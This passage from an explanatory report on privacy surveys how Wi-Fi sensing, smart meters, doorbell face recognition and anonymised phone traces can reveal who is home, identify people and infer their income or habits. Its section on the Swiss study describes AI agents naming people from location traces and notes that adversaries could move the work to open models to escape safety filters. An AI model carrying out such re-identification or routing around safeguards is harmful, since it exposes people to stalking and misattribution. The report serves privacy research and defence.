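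These rates are less useful to a burglar than they sound. If Ruth's flat is empty half the time, a report that it is empty is right about 85% of the time. On an evening when she has a 10% chance of being out, the same report is right 38% of the time, because most "empty" reports then come from LeakyBeam failing to detect her when she is home.

*BFId* (2025), by Todt, Morsbach and Strufe at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, went from detecting people to identifying them. The researchers recruited 197 people and had usable feedback from 161. Each person walked through the same area many times, and a neural network learned to recognise them from four-fifths of their normal walks. It identified the person in the remaining normal walks with 99.5% accuracy, compared with about 0.6% for random guessing. It also worked reliably when people carried a backpack or a crate, although it had learned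 only from normal walks.

To check that the program recognised people rather than some feature of each recording session, the researchers tested it on recordings of the empty room made between participants. Its top two guesses included the previous or next participant only 2.3% of the time.

The program learned to recognise people's walks but not to match them to names. To do that, an adversary would first need recordings labelled by some other means. For example, the adversary could learn Ruth's walk on days when her phone identifies her, then recognise it on a day when she leaves the phone behind.

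The result depends on conditions that a home may not meet. Participants avoided baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heels, and each took part for no more than an hour. The program chose only among people it had been trained to recognize, so the study didn't test how it would classify a stranger. When the researchers trained it on feedback from one device and tested it on feedback from devices elsewhere, accuracy was mostly below 5%. It exceeded 25% in one test, where the two devices were at the same spot but different heights.

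### Doorbells that recognise faces

A doorbell camera also records people who don't live in the home. If one across the street covers Ruth's front door, it can show her leaving at 7.50 and returning at 18.10 with Tom. Face recognition turns such recordings into a list of named sightings without anyone watching the footage.

Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest both offer recognition of familiar faces. They store a face template and let the owner add a name. *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reports that Ring's version can store the facial data of anyone who comes into view. *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense* (Hall, 2026) reports that Google also planned to recognise people by their clothes. In October 2026, Apple announced its own doorbell and cameras with face recognition.

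SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) describes three proposed class actions over face recognition features, one against Amazon and two against Google. The plaintiffs allege that the features create templates of delivery workers, neighbours and passers-by without their consent. The companies have switched the features off in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric consent. Elsewhere, owners can turn them off, as Hawkins's *This Popular Video Doorbell Feature Is Leading To Lawsuits* (2026) explains, but passers-by cannot.

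Matching faces at one door is easier than searching a city's cameras, because there are fewer faces to compare. If 100 strangers pass each day and the owner has saved 20 faces, the doorbell makes 2,000 comparisons a day. At a false-match rate of one in 100,000, it would mistake a stranger for a saved person about once every 50 days. It could make that mistake much more often with a saved person's brother.

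How much a doorbell network reveals depends on who can combine its records. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If doorbells at one stop in ten recognised a particular driver, 150 stops would produce 15 sightings, but each householder would see only one. SmarterArticles cites a CNET report in which the companies say the data stays on the device. If so, anyone wanting to combine the sightings would need records from many homes.

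Police might collect these recordings. In October 2025, Ring announced a partnership with Flock, the plate reader company. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) criticised the partnership as an expansion of police surveillance. Ring ended it after a backlash against its Super Bowl advertisement, according to Techdirt's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026). Police can still ask owners for recordings. The debate has since reached Britain with the arrival of Ring Neighbours. In *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, Sampson (2026) asks whether community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance.

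### From test homes to real ones

Pets, visitors and robot vacuum cleaners make it harder to tell who is in a real home. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a robot vacuum could make LeakyBeam report a person in an empty home. A dog might too, since it moves and breathes. Such mistakes could deter a burglar, but they could also lead a suspicious partner to believe that someone had visited.

Rearranging the furniture would probably make identifying people harder, but have less effect on detecting whether anyone is home. LeakyBeam looks for changes over about 30 seconds, and furniture doesn't normally move in that time. The Karlsruhe program learned how people affected signals in a particular layout. Its poor results with devices in other positions suggest that an adversary might have to retrain it if the router were moved. Todt and colleagues did not test this, and they list moving objects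 and reliability over long periods as open questions.

Both tasks are harder when a home has several residents. If one person is always in, an adversary can learn little from a meter reading about where the others are. Two people who cross a room together affect the same Wi-Fi signal. But an adversary who wants to know which of three residents is at home has far fewer candidates than the 161 in Karlsruhe.

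Sources can also make up for one another's weaknesses. In the earlier example, LeakyBeam's report that Ruth's flat is empty has a 38% chance of being right. Suppose her meter shows only the fridge running, which is five times as likely when she is out as when she is in. If the two sources make independent mistakes, the chance that the flat is empty rises to about 76%. But someone asleep is hard to detect by Wi-Fi and unlikely to use much electricity, so the two sources will sometimes be wrong together.

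### What it costs to disclose less

Less frequent meter readings hide more of the day, but researchers can still study occupancy with hourly readings. A single daily reading would conceal when Ruth went to work, but a holiday would still show because her total would fall from 5.5 kWh to 2.4. She would also lose tariffs that depend on the time of day and much of the detail that could help her save energy. Encryption hides the readings from outsiders but not from a supplier that can decrypt them. A trusted intermediary could instead collect the readings and pass on only totals.

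A battery can hide the pattern from the meter itself by charging when Ruth uses little electricity and discharging when she uses a lot. On the Tuesday in the table, a steady supply of about 230 watts would cover everything she used. The battery would need to store only about 1.3 kWh, but it would have to deliver nearly 9 kilowatts while the shower ran, which is more than many home batteries can supply. Charging and discharging would also waste some electricity. If she went away for a week, the steady supply would eventually have to drop to about 100 watts, unless she wasted power to hide her absence.

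Padding adds meaningless data so that a device's traffic looks the same whether or not anyone is using it. If Ruth watches three hours of television a day at 40 megabytes a minute, she uses 7.2 gigabytes. Padding her traffic to that rate all day would bring the total to 57.6 gigabytes, eight times as much. Cameras can also send video at a constant rate, but Yetim and colleagues note that such defences can use more bandwidth, add delay or reduce picture quality. Many older cameras would be hard to update.

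For Wi-Fi, Xiao and colleagues propose a cheaper defence. The router multiplies its test signal by a random matrix Q, which changes for each feedback packet. The device then returns a scrambled version, V′, of the true feedback V. The router knows Q and can undo the change:

V = Q · V′

Because a listener doesn't know Q, LeakyBeam's accuracy fell in tests from 89.7% to about 51%, close to guessing. Simulations showed almost no loss of network speed, and devices such as phones needed no changes. The researchers tested the method against occupancy detection, not against the Karlsruhe identification program. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) notes that most earlier defences lack formal privacy guarantees and often make beamforming less effective.

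Encrypting the feedback would keep out listeners who don't have the network's credentials, but it would require changing the Wi-Fi standard and might leave older devices incompatible. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2025) called for privacy safeguards in 802.11bf, a standard for using Wi-Fi as a sensor.

Local processing means that a device analyses its data inside the home instead of sending it to a company. A doorbell could compare faces itself and immediately delete those it doesn't recognise. The doorbell would need enough computing power to do this, and its owner would have no stored template to search for an unknown visitor later. If the doorbell sends Ruth an encrypted alert whenever somebody arrives, a neighbour could still tell from the timing of the alerts when she has visitors.

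## How is a trace without a name tied to a person?

Ruth's electricity supplier knows whose flat it is metering, and a neighbour with a smart doorbell can type in her name. Location data from phones often comes without names. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reports that brokers call this data anonymised but in practice remove only direct identifiers, such as names, and leave the movements at full resolution. Each phone's sightings still share an arbitrary number, which links them into a trace.

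An adversary who knows a few of Ruth's movements can look for the trace that contains them. One who knows nothing about her can use a trace to work out where the phone's owner lives, and then find out who lives there.

### Why a few points are enough

Suppose a colleague of Ruth's gets phone location records without names for a city of a million people, and remembers four times and places they saw her. If one person in 100 was in the right area each time, about 10,000 traces fit the first memory, 100 fit the first two and one fits the first three. The chance that any stranger's trace fits all four is about 1%, so the trace that fits is almost certainly Ruth's.

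Real movements overlap more than this, because Ruth is often in the same place as her neighbours in the evening and her colleagues during office hours. *Unique in the Crowd* (De Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) used 15 months of records for 1.5 million people, which placed each person by the hour and by the nearest phone mast. Four points were enough to single out 95% of them. In a BBC interview quoted in *Identifying People from Mobile Phone Location Data*, De Montjoye compared this with fingerprints, which take 12 points to identify.

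Making the records coarser reduced uniqueness only slowly, roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. If that rule held exactly, making the data ten times coarser would lower the share of people who could be singled out from 95% to about 75%.

Some researchers objected that these datasets were too small, and that many more people would share any four points in a whole country's records. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of phone records from a million people. Four points singled out 98% of them, three points 93% and two points 69%. Using a statistical model fitted to the same records, they estimated that four points would single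 out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

The arithmetic of Ruth's colleague shows why the size of a dataset matters so little. A dataset 60 times larger has about 60 times as many chance matches, but one more point removes 99% of them.

The 93% is an estimate, and Farzanehfar and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They proved that if people's traces are independent of one another, uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows. Extending the measured fall in a straight line therefore gives the lower bound, which is 22% for four points and 87% for five. They also showed that El Emam's method assumes everyone is either unique or has exactly one match. In their data, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, when the real figure was about 70%.

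How easily a person can be identified also depends on how many records they leave. In Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and more points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. Only 37% of the city's mobile users called frequently, compared with 80% in the United States, and people who rarely call leave fewer records to match.

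None of these results put a name to anyone. Even a unique trace needs a second source that connects some of its points to a name, such as geotagged posts or a colleague's memory. The studies also took the known points from the trace itself, so every point was correct. Points from a second source can be wrong, and a single misremembered time could rule out the right trace.

### Finding home and work

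An adversary without such memories can start with where the phone is at night. De Sojo, Lucchini and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection* that people have about a 75% chance of being at home between midnight and 6.00, and about a 50% chance of being at work between 9.00 and 16.00 on a working day.

The program HoWDe works out which place a phone was at for most of each hour. It then calculates each place's share of the night hours that have data. If Ruth's phone recorded four of the six night hours and was in her flat for all four, the flat scores 100% for that night, rather than the 67% it would score if the missing hours counted. The program averages these scores over about four weeks and picks the place with the highest average as her home. To find her workplace, it uses office hours over about six weeks and gives priority to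 places she visits on many different days. If no place scores high enough, it gives no answer.

De Sojo and colleagues checked the program against homes and workplaces that people had reported themselves:

| Setting | No answer | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Home, lenient | 4% | 93% |
| Home, strict | 39% | 97% |
| Work, lenient | 21% | 84% |
| Work, strict | 40% | 88% |

The lenient setting finds the right home in 89% of all cases and the strict one in 60%. An adversary searching thousands of traces for easy targets might prefer the strict setting, but a stalker interested in one person would do better with the lenient one. Both did worse on a second group of 500 people in five middle-income countries, where home accuracy was 72% and 88%. Those records came from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted routines. Experts had labelled the homes in this group by studying the traces.

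Choosing the right place from a list is easier than locating a person's exact home. In *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software*, Recalde, Sameen and colleagues (2026) divided the map into 50-metre squares and looked for the one where each phone spent the most time at night. The average error was 22 metres for ten volunteers, close enough to suggest a particular house, but 787 metres for participants in a larger Boston study. The Boston errors varied widely, so a few very bad guesses probably account for much of that average. Methods like these can fail for night-shift workers, people with two homes and phones that report only occasionally.

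Home and work together reveal much more than either alone, because people who live in the same street scatter to different workplaces. Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, measured this with US Census Bureau data on 103 million workers. The data were synthetic, but the bureau had designed them to preserve the real pattern of commuting. For each worker, Golle and Partridge counted the people who shared both the same home area and the same work area:

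| Size of area | People sharing the median worker's pair |
|---|---|
| Census block (often one city block) | 1 |
| Census tract (similar to a US postcode area) | 21 |
| County | 34,980 |

A typical tract is home to about 1,480 workers, and also knowing the tract where a person works rules out nearly 99% of them. Phone masts give a rougher location. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes research in which up to 35% of users could be singled out by their two most-used masts, probably those nearest home and work.

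Golle and Partridge assumed that if only one person has a particular pair of home and workplace, an adversary will find out who it is. They called this assumption conservative and acknowledged that there might be no directory linking people's homes to their workplaces.

### From an address to a name in 2007

*Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (Krumm, 2007) used location data to find drivers' names. Krumm lent GPS receivers to drivers, mostly Microsoft employees and their families, and used at least two weeks of data from each of 172 cars. His best method for locating a driver's home took the middle of the places where the car last stopped before 3 a.m. each night. Half of its estimates were within about 61 metres of the actual home.

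Krumm then submitted each estimated position to a free online phone directory. With his best methods, he identified nine of the 172 drivers by name, or about 5%. When he looked only for the correct address, he found it for 22 drivers, or almost 13%.

Much of the failure was due to the tools available at the time. The software that turned coordinates into addresses assumed that houses were evenly spaced along a street, so an unusually wide plot could shift the result to the wrong house. It matched only 1.2% of the recorded points to the driver's own address, although people surely spend more time at home than that. The directory had no entry for 43% of the drivers' addresses and listed a different name for another 11%. A further 13% of drivers lived in buildings with several homes, where the location of a parked car does little to show which home is the driver's.

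Even with every driver's exact address, Krumm could have found only 33% of the names, or about 57 people. He also pointed out that an adversary might not know which few of the 172 answers were right.

### Handing the search to AI agents

Thees and colleagues repeated the attempt in Switzerland with AI agents, which are language models that can search the web, read what they find and decide what to look for next. They recruited 43 people who agreed to the use of their home and work addresses, then simulated three weeks of phone data around those addresses, with gaps, position errors and invented leisure stops.

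The system first estimates where the person lives and works, converts those locations to addresses, and checks what kind of building the home is in. It then searches public sources for people connected with those addresses and looks for independent confirmation of the best candidate. It stops if the evidence is too weak at any stage. The agents used no fake accounts and contacted nobody. The researchers have not released their code or instructions.

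To judge the results, the researchers searched the web themselves to establish who could be named at all:

| What public sources allowed | Agents named a person | Agents found only a household | Agents gave no identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Finding only the household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The agents correctly named 18 of the 25 people who could be named (72%), which is 42% of all 43. Of the 19 names they gave, 18 were right. In the two cases in the top row where they found only a household, it was the right one, which revealed the person's surname. In two of the five cases with no identification, they had found the right name but judged the evidence too weak.

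Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes. The whole experiment cost about $96, or $5.35 per correct name. At the same rate, 1,000 traces would cost $2,240 and take about three days with four running at once, as in the study. Directory websites might block that many searches, but the study was too small to show whether they would.

For an adversary, the 18 correct names out of 19 may matter more than the 72%. Krumm's method gave an answer for everyone and was usually wrong, whereas the agents mostly gave no name when they couldn't identify someone. But the one wrong name would attach somebody else's movements to an innocent person, who might not know why they were under suspicion.

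### How far the Swiss result reaches

With only 25 people who could be named, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 52% and 86%, even if they had been a random sample. They were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and many were easy to find online. Of the 43, 33 appeared by name on a company website, 32 had a LinkedIn profile and 19 were in a public residential register. People in that register were easier to name. The rate could be much lower in a group with fewer office workers or in a country with less open records.

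Housing matters as much as online presence. An exact address may lead to one family in a house, but to dozens of unrelated people in a block of flats. Of the participants, 21 lived in buildings with one household and 22 in buildings with several. The agents used a Swiss government register to check how many homes each building contained, and were more cautious when there were several. Ruth's flat would give her some protection, unless a website named her as an employee at the place where her phone is during the day. Many other countries have similar registers, but where there is none, an adversary would have to rely on rougher information.

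The simulation could have made the task easier than it would be in reality. The researchers based it on a real broker's dataset, but one program generated all the traces and centred them on the correct addresses. Real positions may be noisier, and a phone's owner may not sleep at home every night. The simulation could also have made the task harder, because its leisure stops were meaningless, whereas a real trace might include weekly visits to a sports club that publishes its team list.

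The two studies differ in too many ways for the rise from Krumm's 5% to 42% to show how much AI contributed. Krumm used real car journeys and one directory, while Thees and colleagues used simulated phone traces, workplaces as well as homes, and a web with nearly two more decades of personal information. They didn't test a conventional program or a human investigator on the same traces, and they ran each case only once. Their experiment does show that the search no longer needs a person's attention, which they argue also affects whether the law should treat such traces as identifiable.

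The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model whose safety filters restrict some privacy-sensitive requests. Thees and colleagues expect that an adversary could instead run parts of the process on a freely available model, leaving no record with an AI company. They also suggest that adding face recognition or people-search services could make the agents more successful.

### Joining up separate trips

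All these methods need a trace that covers several days. An organisation that publishes journeys, such as a cycling app, can try to prevent anyone from linking a person's trips by giving every trip a new number. Ruth's Monday ride to work then has no visible connection to her Tuesday ride.

An adversary can infer which trips the same person made from where and when they start and end. If one ride ends outside a block of flats in the evening and another starts there the next morning, the same person may have made both. The inference is weak at a railway station that 500 cyclists use and strong on a lane with one house.

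In 2025, researchers tested this kind of linking on two real datasets of GPS trips and found a significant risk of re-identification even when the trips had no user numbers attached. People who often went to places that few others visited tended to be most at risk. Cutting off the beginning and end of each trip, a common way to hide home addresses, may not prevent re-identification. If Ruth is the only person who regularly cycles along a certain canal and then through a certain industrial estate, the middle of her route is distinctive enough to identify her.

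Other researchers removed even the trip numbers, leaving only positions and times, all mixed together. Their program sorted these into individual paths with more than 90% accuracy on two datasets by working out which positions a person moving at a normal speed could have reached next. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reversed more elaborate safeguards on a Japanese release of 100,000 people's traces.

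### When the name comes with the sighting

Sightings from faces and number plates often come with a name, so they don't need this matching. They can also supply the outside points needed to identify a nameless trace. Suppose a plate reader records Ruth's car on the ring road at 8.10. Many phones in a broker's dataset may have passed the same spot at that time. But a car scanned 2.3 times a day, roughly the American average for Flock's cameras, is recorded four times in under two days. If only one phone was present all four times, it probably belongs to someone in Ruth's car, and its trace also shows where that person went on foot.

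New York's published taxi trip records disguised each cab's ID so poorly that it could be recovered, according to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*. Press photographs of celebrities often showed the cab's ID, so anyone could match the celebrity to a trip in the records.

This method can still give the wrong name. If Tom borrows Ruth's car for two days, the four plate readings will match his phone's locations, but the car is registered to Ruth, so everywhere he has been will be attributed to her.

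## How are personal attributes worked out from the places someone visits?

To learn something about Ruth from her trace, an adversary has to find where she stopped, match each stop to a point of interest, summarise the visits and then infer an attribute from the summary.

### Finding the stops

Suppose a data broker holds last month's trace from Ruth's phone, with a position every minute. Most of the daytime positions are from journeys. Stop detection uses a maximum distance and a minimum time to pick out the positions where she stayed in one place. The version in *Identifying Points of Interest and Similar Individuals from Raw GPS Data* (2019) adds positions to a group while each is within 200 metres of the one before. If the group lasts more than 20 minutes, it counts as a stop, and the software places it at the average of the positions. Ruth's 40 minutes at the clinic would count as a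 stop, but a wait at traffic lights would be too short.

Researchers disagree about the right limits. *Stay-point Identification as Curve Extrema* (2017) lists studies that used anything from 50 seconds to 20 minutes, and from 20 metres to 200. The choice affects which visits are detected. In *Personalized Visited-POI Assignment to Individual Raw GPS Trajectories* (2019), 89% of the stops found with limits of 200 metres and 30 minutes were real, but those limits found only 33% of the real stops, because more than two-thirds of them lasted less than half an hour. The same limits would detect Ruth's appointment but miss her five minutes at the pharmacy afterwards.

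### Was it the clinic or the café?

The simplest way to match a stop to a place is to pick the nearest one on a map. *Mobility-Embedded POIs* (2026) first checks whether the stop falls inside a building's outline. If not, it takes the nearest place within 100 metres, and if there is none, it labels the visit "unknown".

The place nearest to a phone's recorded position is often not the one the person visited. According to *POIFormer* (Saxena, Alkhadra and colleagues, 2025), a modern phone's position is typically off by 7 to 13 metres in the open and by about 20 metres indoors or among tall buildings, while a dense city centre can have more than 50 places within 100 metres.

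Other evidence can correct for this. Suppose Ruth's phone stayed still from 1.52 to 2.32 on a Tuesday, 10 metres from a café and 20 metres from a clinic. Both places get the same number of visitors on Tuesdays. If position errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 15 metres, the weight for a place at distance d is exp(−d² / (2 × 15²)), so the café gets about twice the weight of the clinic.

The café is open for ten hours and the clinic from 1.00 to 5.00. If visitors arrive evenly during opening hours, 10% of the café's customers and 25% of the clinic's patients arrive between 1.00 and 2.00. Suppose also that 10% of café visits and 30% of clinic visits last 35 to 45 minutes.

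| Evidence | Café | Clinic | Chance it was the clinic, so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the stop | 0.80 | 0.41 | 34% |
| Arrived between 1.00 and 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Stayed 35 to 45 minutes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 79% |

The clinic is almost four times as likely as the café, although it is twice as far away. If Ruth had arrived at the same position at 11.00, when the clinic was shut, the café would have been more likely.

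POIFormer, the program that Saxena and colleagues built, does this with patterns learned from data. For a place with a single category c, such as "clinic", its score is

score = Pr(t, l | c) · Pr(c | H)

The first term is how common visits to that kind of place are at time t and location l, estimated from many people's past visits. The second is how likely this person is to visit that kind of place, given H, the other places they visited before and after.

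The researchers tested POIFormer on simulated residents of Los Angeles, with position errors added. The nearest place was correct for 26% of stops. POIFormer's first choice was correct for 72%, compared with 70% for a method from the data company SafeGraph that uses detailed building outlines. The correct place was among POIFormer's top three for 91% of stops. On real traces from 81 people around Lausanne, where places are further apart, the nearest place was correct 69% of the time even with extra errors added, and POIFormer reached 92%. Ruth's clinic visit is therefore much easier to identify in a small town than in a busy shopping street.

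Some companies that supply location data restrict which places researchers may match it to. *Living in a pandemic* (2021), a study of American phone traces, removed health-related places, spiritual centres, government buildings and prisons under its data supplier's policy. Such a policy protects people only from those who follow it, because anyone with the coordinates can match them to places using another map.

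### Turning visits into a description

The next step is to summarise how often, when and for how long someone visits each kind of place. If Ruth made 40 visits last month to places other than home and work, with 16 to restaurants and cafés, 12 to shops, 8 to a gym and 4 to the clinic, her profile is 40% dining, 30% shopping, 20% sport and 10% health.

An adversary can infer an attribute from such a summary with a rule, such as that someone who stops briefly at a school before 9 am and after 3 pm on most school days is probably a parent. This rule is easy to check, but it would also match a childminder. A trained classifier learns from people whose attribute is already known, and can combine dozens of weak clues that nobody would think to write into a rule. A language model can take the visits as text and answer a question about the person without training on labelled traces.

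### Labelling places and profiling people

Wiedemann, Janowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Where you go is who you are*, tested how well a trained classifier can do the middle steps when positions are inexact. They used Foursquare check-ins, which are posts whose true place was known, from 1,083 people in New York and 2,293 in Tokyo in 2012 and 2013. They left out homes and workplaces, which are easy to find by other means, and sorted the other places into 12 categories, such as dining, nightlife and spiritual centres.

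The classifier had to categorize each visited place correctly and estimate each person's profile, meaning the share of their visits in each category. To see how distinctive the estimated profiles were, the researchers checked whether a person's true profile was among the five closest to the estimate.

They moved each position to a random point within a chosen radius, and tested the classifier on people it had not seen in training. With a radius of 100 metres, the results were:

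| Information used | Places labelled correctly | True profile among the closest five |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 16% | 0.3% |
| Timing only | 34% | 2% |
| Nearest place on the map | 46% | 18% |
| All surrounding places | 58% | 33% |
| Surrounding places and timing | 62% | 40% |

Looking at all the surrounding places helps because similar businesses cluster. If 15 of the 20 nearest places are restaurants, Ruth probably went to a restaurant, whichever one it was. The classifier did only about five percentage points worse when the researchers trained it on some parts of a city and tested it on another, so an adversary wouldn't need labelled visits from Ruth's neighbourhood.

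A profile can also be roughly right when many of the labels are wrong. Suppose the classifier gives each of ten visits a 60% chance of being dining and a 40% chance of being health. Counting only the most likely label for each visit gives a profile of 100% dining. Averaging the probabilities gives 60% dining and 40% health, which is closer to the truth if four of the visits were to a clinic. Wiedemann and colleagues found that averaging gave clearly better profiles.

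Accuracy fell quickly as positions became less exact. In New York, the classifier labelled 59% of places correctly at 100 metres and 50% at 200 metres. Beyond one kilometre, the position added almost nothing to accuracy. The paper's figures for matching profiles at these larger distances are inconsistent, but it also reports that, for the median person, an adversary was 11 times as likely to be right as someone guessing at random at 100 metres, 3.7 times at 200 metres and 2.1 times at 400. With 1,083 people to choose from, 11 times the random chance is still only about 1%, although some people were far easier to pick out than the median.

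### What the clock gives away

The classifier labelled 30% of places correctly in New York and 39% in Tokyo even without position data. It used the hour and day of each visit, how often the person returned, and the time until their next check-in.

This works because different activities happen at different times. Suppose 10% of all visits are to bars and clubs, and 40% of those begin after 10 p.m., compared with 2% of other visits. A visit that begins at 10.30 p.m. then has a 69% chance of being to a bar or club, wherever it took place. Moving Ruth's position by a kilometre without also changing the time does not hide this.

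Timing mattered even more in a Swiss study that tracked people's phones for two to three months. Wiedemann and colleagues used five broad categories: work, education, sport and recreation, dining, and leisure. Random guesses of the category were right 37% of the time, compared with 55% for guesses based on timing alone and 62% for guesses based on both timing and surrounding places. The true profile was among the five closest matches for only 6.5% of people, compared with 1% by chance.

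The Swiss figures are probably a better guide to what an adversary could do with a broker's data. Every Foursquare visit was to a place on Foursquare's own map, whereas real traces include visits to friends' homes and walks in the park. Replacing Foursquare's map with the free OpenStreetMap reduced accuracy at 100 metres from 62% to 50%, and the share of profiles matched from 40% to 16%.

### Asking a language model to guess

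*HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer age, income and education without training a classifier. Its program turns a week of visits into a diary that records the place, times, length and type of activity for each visit, and adds summary figures such as the average number of activities on weekdays. It then prompts a language model in three stages. The model first lists facts from the diary, such as kinds of places and regular hours, and then describes the person's habits, including how they seem to spend money. Finally, it chooses a category, such as one of six income bands, and gives its reasons, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and some alternatives.

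The researchers tested two small, freely available models on 6,000 people from a simulated Los Angeles:

| Attribute | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Picking a category at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 categories) | 44% | 37% | 25% |
| Education (5 categories) | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Income (6 categories) | 29% | 29% | 17% |

Random picking is an easy standard to beat, because always choosing the most common category could do better. The models were also poor at recognising the rarer groups. Their F1 score on income was about 0.14 out of 1. This score is low when a program misses many members of a group or wrongly assigns many people to it, and it gives small groups the same weight as large ones.

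The paper's abstract calls the data real, but the test set, NUMOSIM, is synthetic. Stanford, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *NUMOSIM* that a neural network trained on an American travel survey generated a schedule of activities from each invented person's demographic details. A separate procedure then chose the places, using information such as typical commuting times and distances. *NUMOSIM* doesn't say whether richer people were sent to more expensive shops. If they weren't, the data contained no link between wealth and the luxury or budget venues that a language model looked for, and the model might do better on real traces. It might also do worse, because real people may follow their demographic group's habits less closely than simulated ones. More capable models might get higher scores, since both of those tested are far behind the best available in late 2026.

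### What real traces show about income

Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, used much rarer data, a week of real phone traces from 5,000 residents of Shenzhen, linked to records of each person's age, gender, occupation and income. They summarised each trace with 18 measurements, such as how far the person ranged, how regular their days were and how varied their destinations. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

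They scored it by AUC. If the classifier compares one person who earns more than the median with one who earns less, the AUC is the chance that it gives the higher earner the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, used the same measure on travel diaries from about 16,600 people around Seattle. The table gives the best score from each study:

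| Attribute | Shenzhen phone traces | Seattle travel diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Age | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| White-collar job | 0.55 | Not tested |
| Number of children in the household | Not tested | 0.86 |

Differences between the two studies help explain the large gap for age. The Seattle surveys included children, who are easy to recognise by their trips to school, while the Shenzhen test was only to predict whether someone was 40 or over. The diaries also stated the purpose of each trip, which an adversary with a phone trace would have to infer.

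An AUC of about 0.7 shows that income affects how people move, but it is a weak basis for judging an individual. In the Seattle data, the best program put 56% of people in the correct income band out of five. About 54% lived in households that earned more than $100,000, so always choosing that band would have been nearly as accurate. When Uğurel and colleagues trained their programs on surveys from 2017 and 2019 and tested them on the 2023 survey, the best AUC for income fell to 0.62.

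The Shenzhen income records may also have a weakness, because they came with the data rather than from asking people, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how income was determined. If someone estimated it partly from where people live or go, the classifier learned to reproduce that estimate.

Wang and colleagues mainly studied the reverse question, whether telling a language model about a person helps it predict where they will go next. GPT-5.5 ranked 100 possible destinations for each of 1,000 people. Its first choice was right 5.6% of the time with no history from earlier days, and 18.5% of the time with six days of history. Adding the person's age, gender, occupation and income to the six days of history raised this only to 19.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no detectable gain either.

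The added details did affect GPT-5.5's predictions. When the researchers gave it another person's details instead, accuracy fell from 20.4% to 15.0% among the 800 people in that test. But even the correct details indicate only what similar people tend to do, while a trace records the person's own movements. In 55% of cases, the next destination was somewhere the person had already been that week. A simple rule that favoured each person's most frequent and recent destinations was right 33% of the time, much more often than the language model.

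The accuracy figures depend heavily on the 99 wrong destinations in each list. In the main test, these were all close to the person's current position, and GPT-5.5 was right 22% of the time on a sample of 300 people. When they were popular places from across the city, it was right 64% of the time for the same people. The comparison with and without personal details is still fair, because both versions used the same lists.

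A company could therefore delete everyone's income from its records with almost no effect on its predictions, but the location traces it kept would still contain clues to those incomes.

### Judging people by their company

An adversary can also learn about Ruth from the people around her. Suppose she and Tom each spend one evening in ten at the same pub. If they chose their evenings independently, they would both be there about once in 100 evenings. If their phones are there together on ten of those 100 evenings, they probably know each other or both go to the Thursday quiz. If they also leave together or meet elsewhere, friendship is the more likely explanation.

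The time and place of these co-locations suggest what kind of relationship the people have. Two phones that are at the same address most nights probably belong to a couple, relatives or flatmates, while two that are together only in an office on weekdays probably belong to colleagues. Regular meetings of a larger group suggest a club or other organisation.

This lets an adversary classify someone using information about other people who visit the same place. Suppose 20 phones gather every Thursday evening in a building labelled only "hall" on the map. The adversary can name eight of the owners, and six of those appear on a choir's website. If the other 12 are similar, each has about a 75% chance of being in the choir. Ruth is one of the 12, so she is labelled a choir member, although neither the map nor anything she has published mentions singing. She might instead be the caretaker, or be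 giving her mother a lift. The 75% estimate may also be too high, because choir members who appear on the website are easier to name.

The best evidence here on companions comes from the Seattle diaries, in which people recorded whether they travelled alone, with their household or with others. Age, income, gender and household size together explained 22% of the variation in how often people had company, but only 1% of the variation in how often they combined different kinds of transport. Women, people with higher incomes and people in larger households travelled with others more often, and older people less often.

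Companion data added less to the actual predictions. When Uğurel and colleagues gave it to their programs along with all the other data, the best AUC for income rose from 0.68 to 0.69 and the best for number of children did not change. The other data already contained some of the same information, because the diaries showed who drove alone and who shared a car. The study also relied on what people wrote down, so it doesn't show how accurately an adversary could recognise a family or a choir from phones that are repeatedly near each other.

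### What language models change

Building a classifier takes labelled traces and someone who can choose the measurements and train the program. An adversary can skip both by asking a language model in plain words. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, argues that this lets many more people make sophisticated inferences, although its examples involve conversations and photographs rather than traces. Researchers also use language models for parts of the work. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, describes a program that infers whether people are working, running errands or at leisure, then uses the answers to improve predictions of where they will go next.

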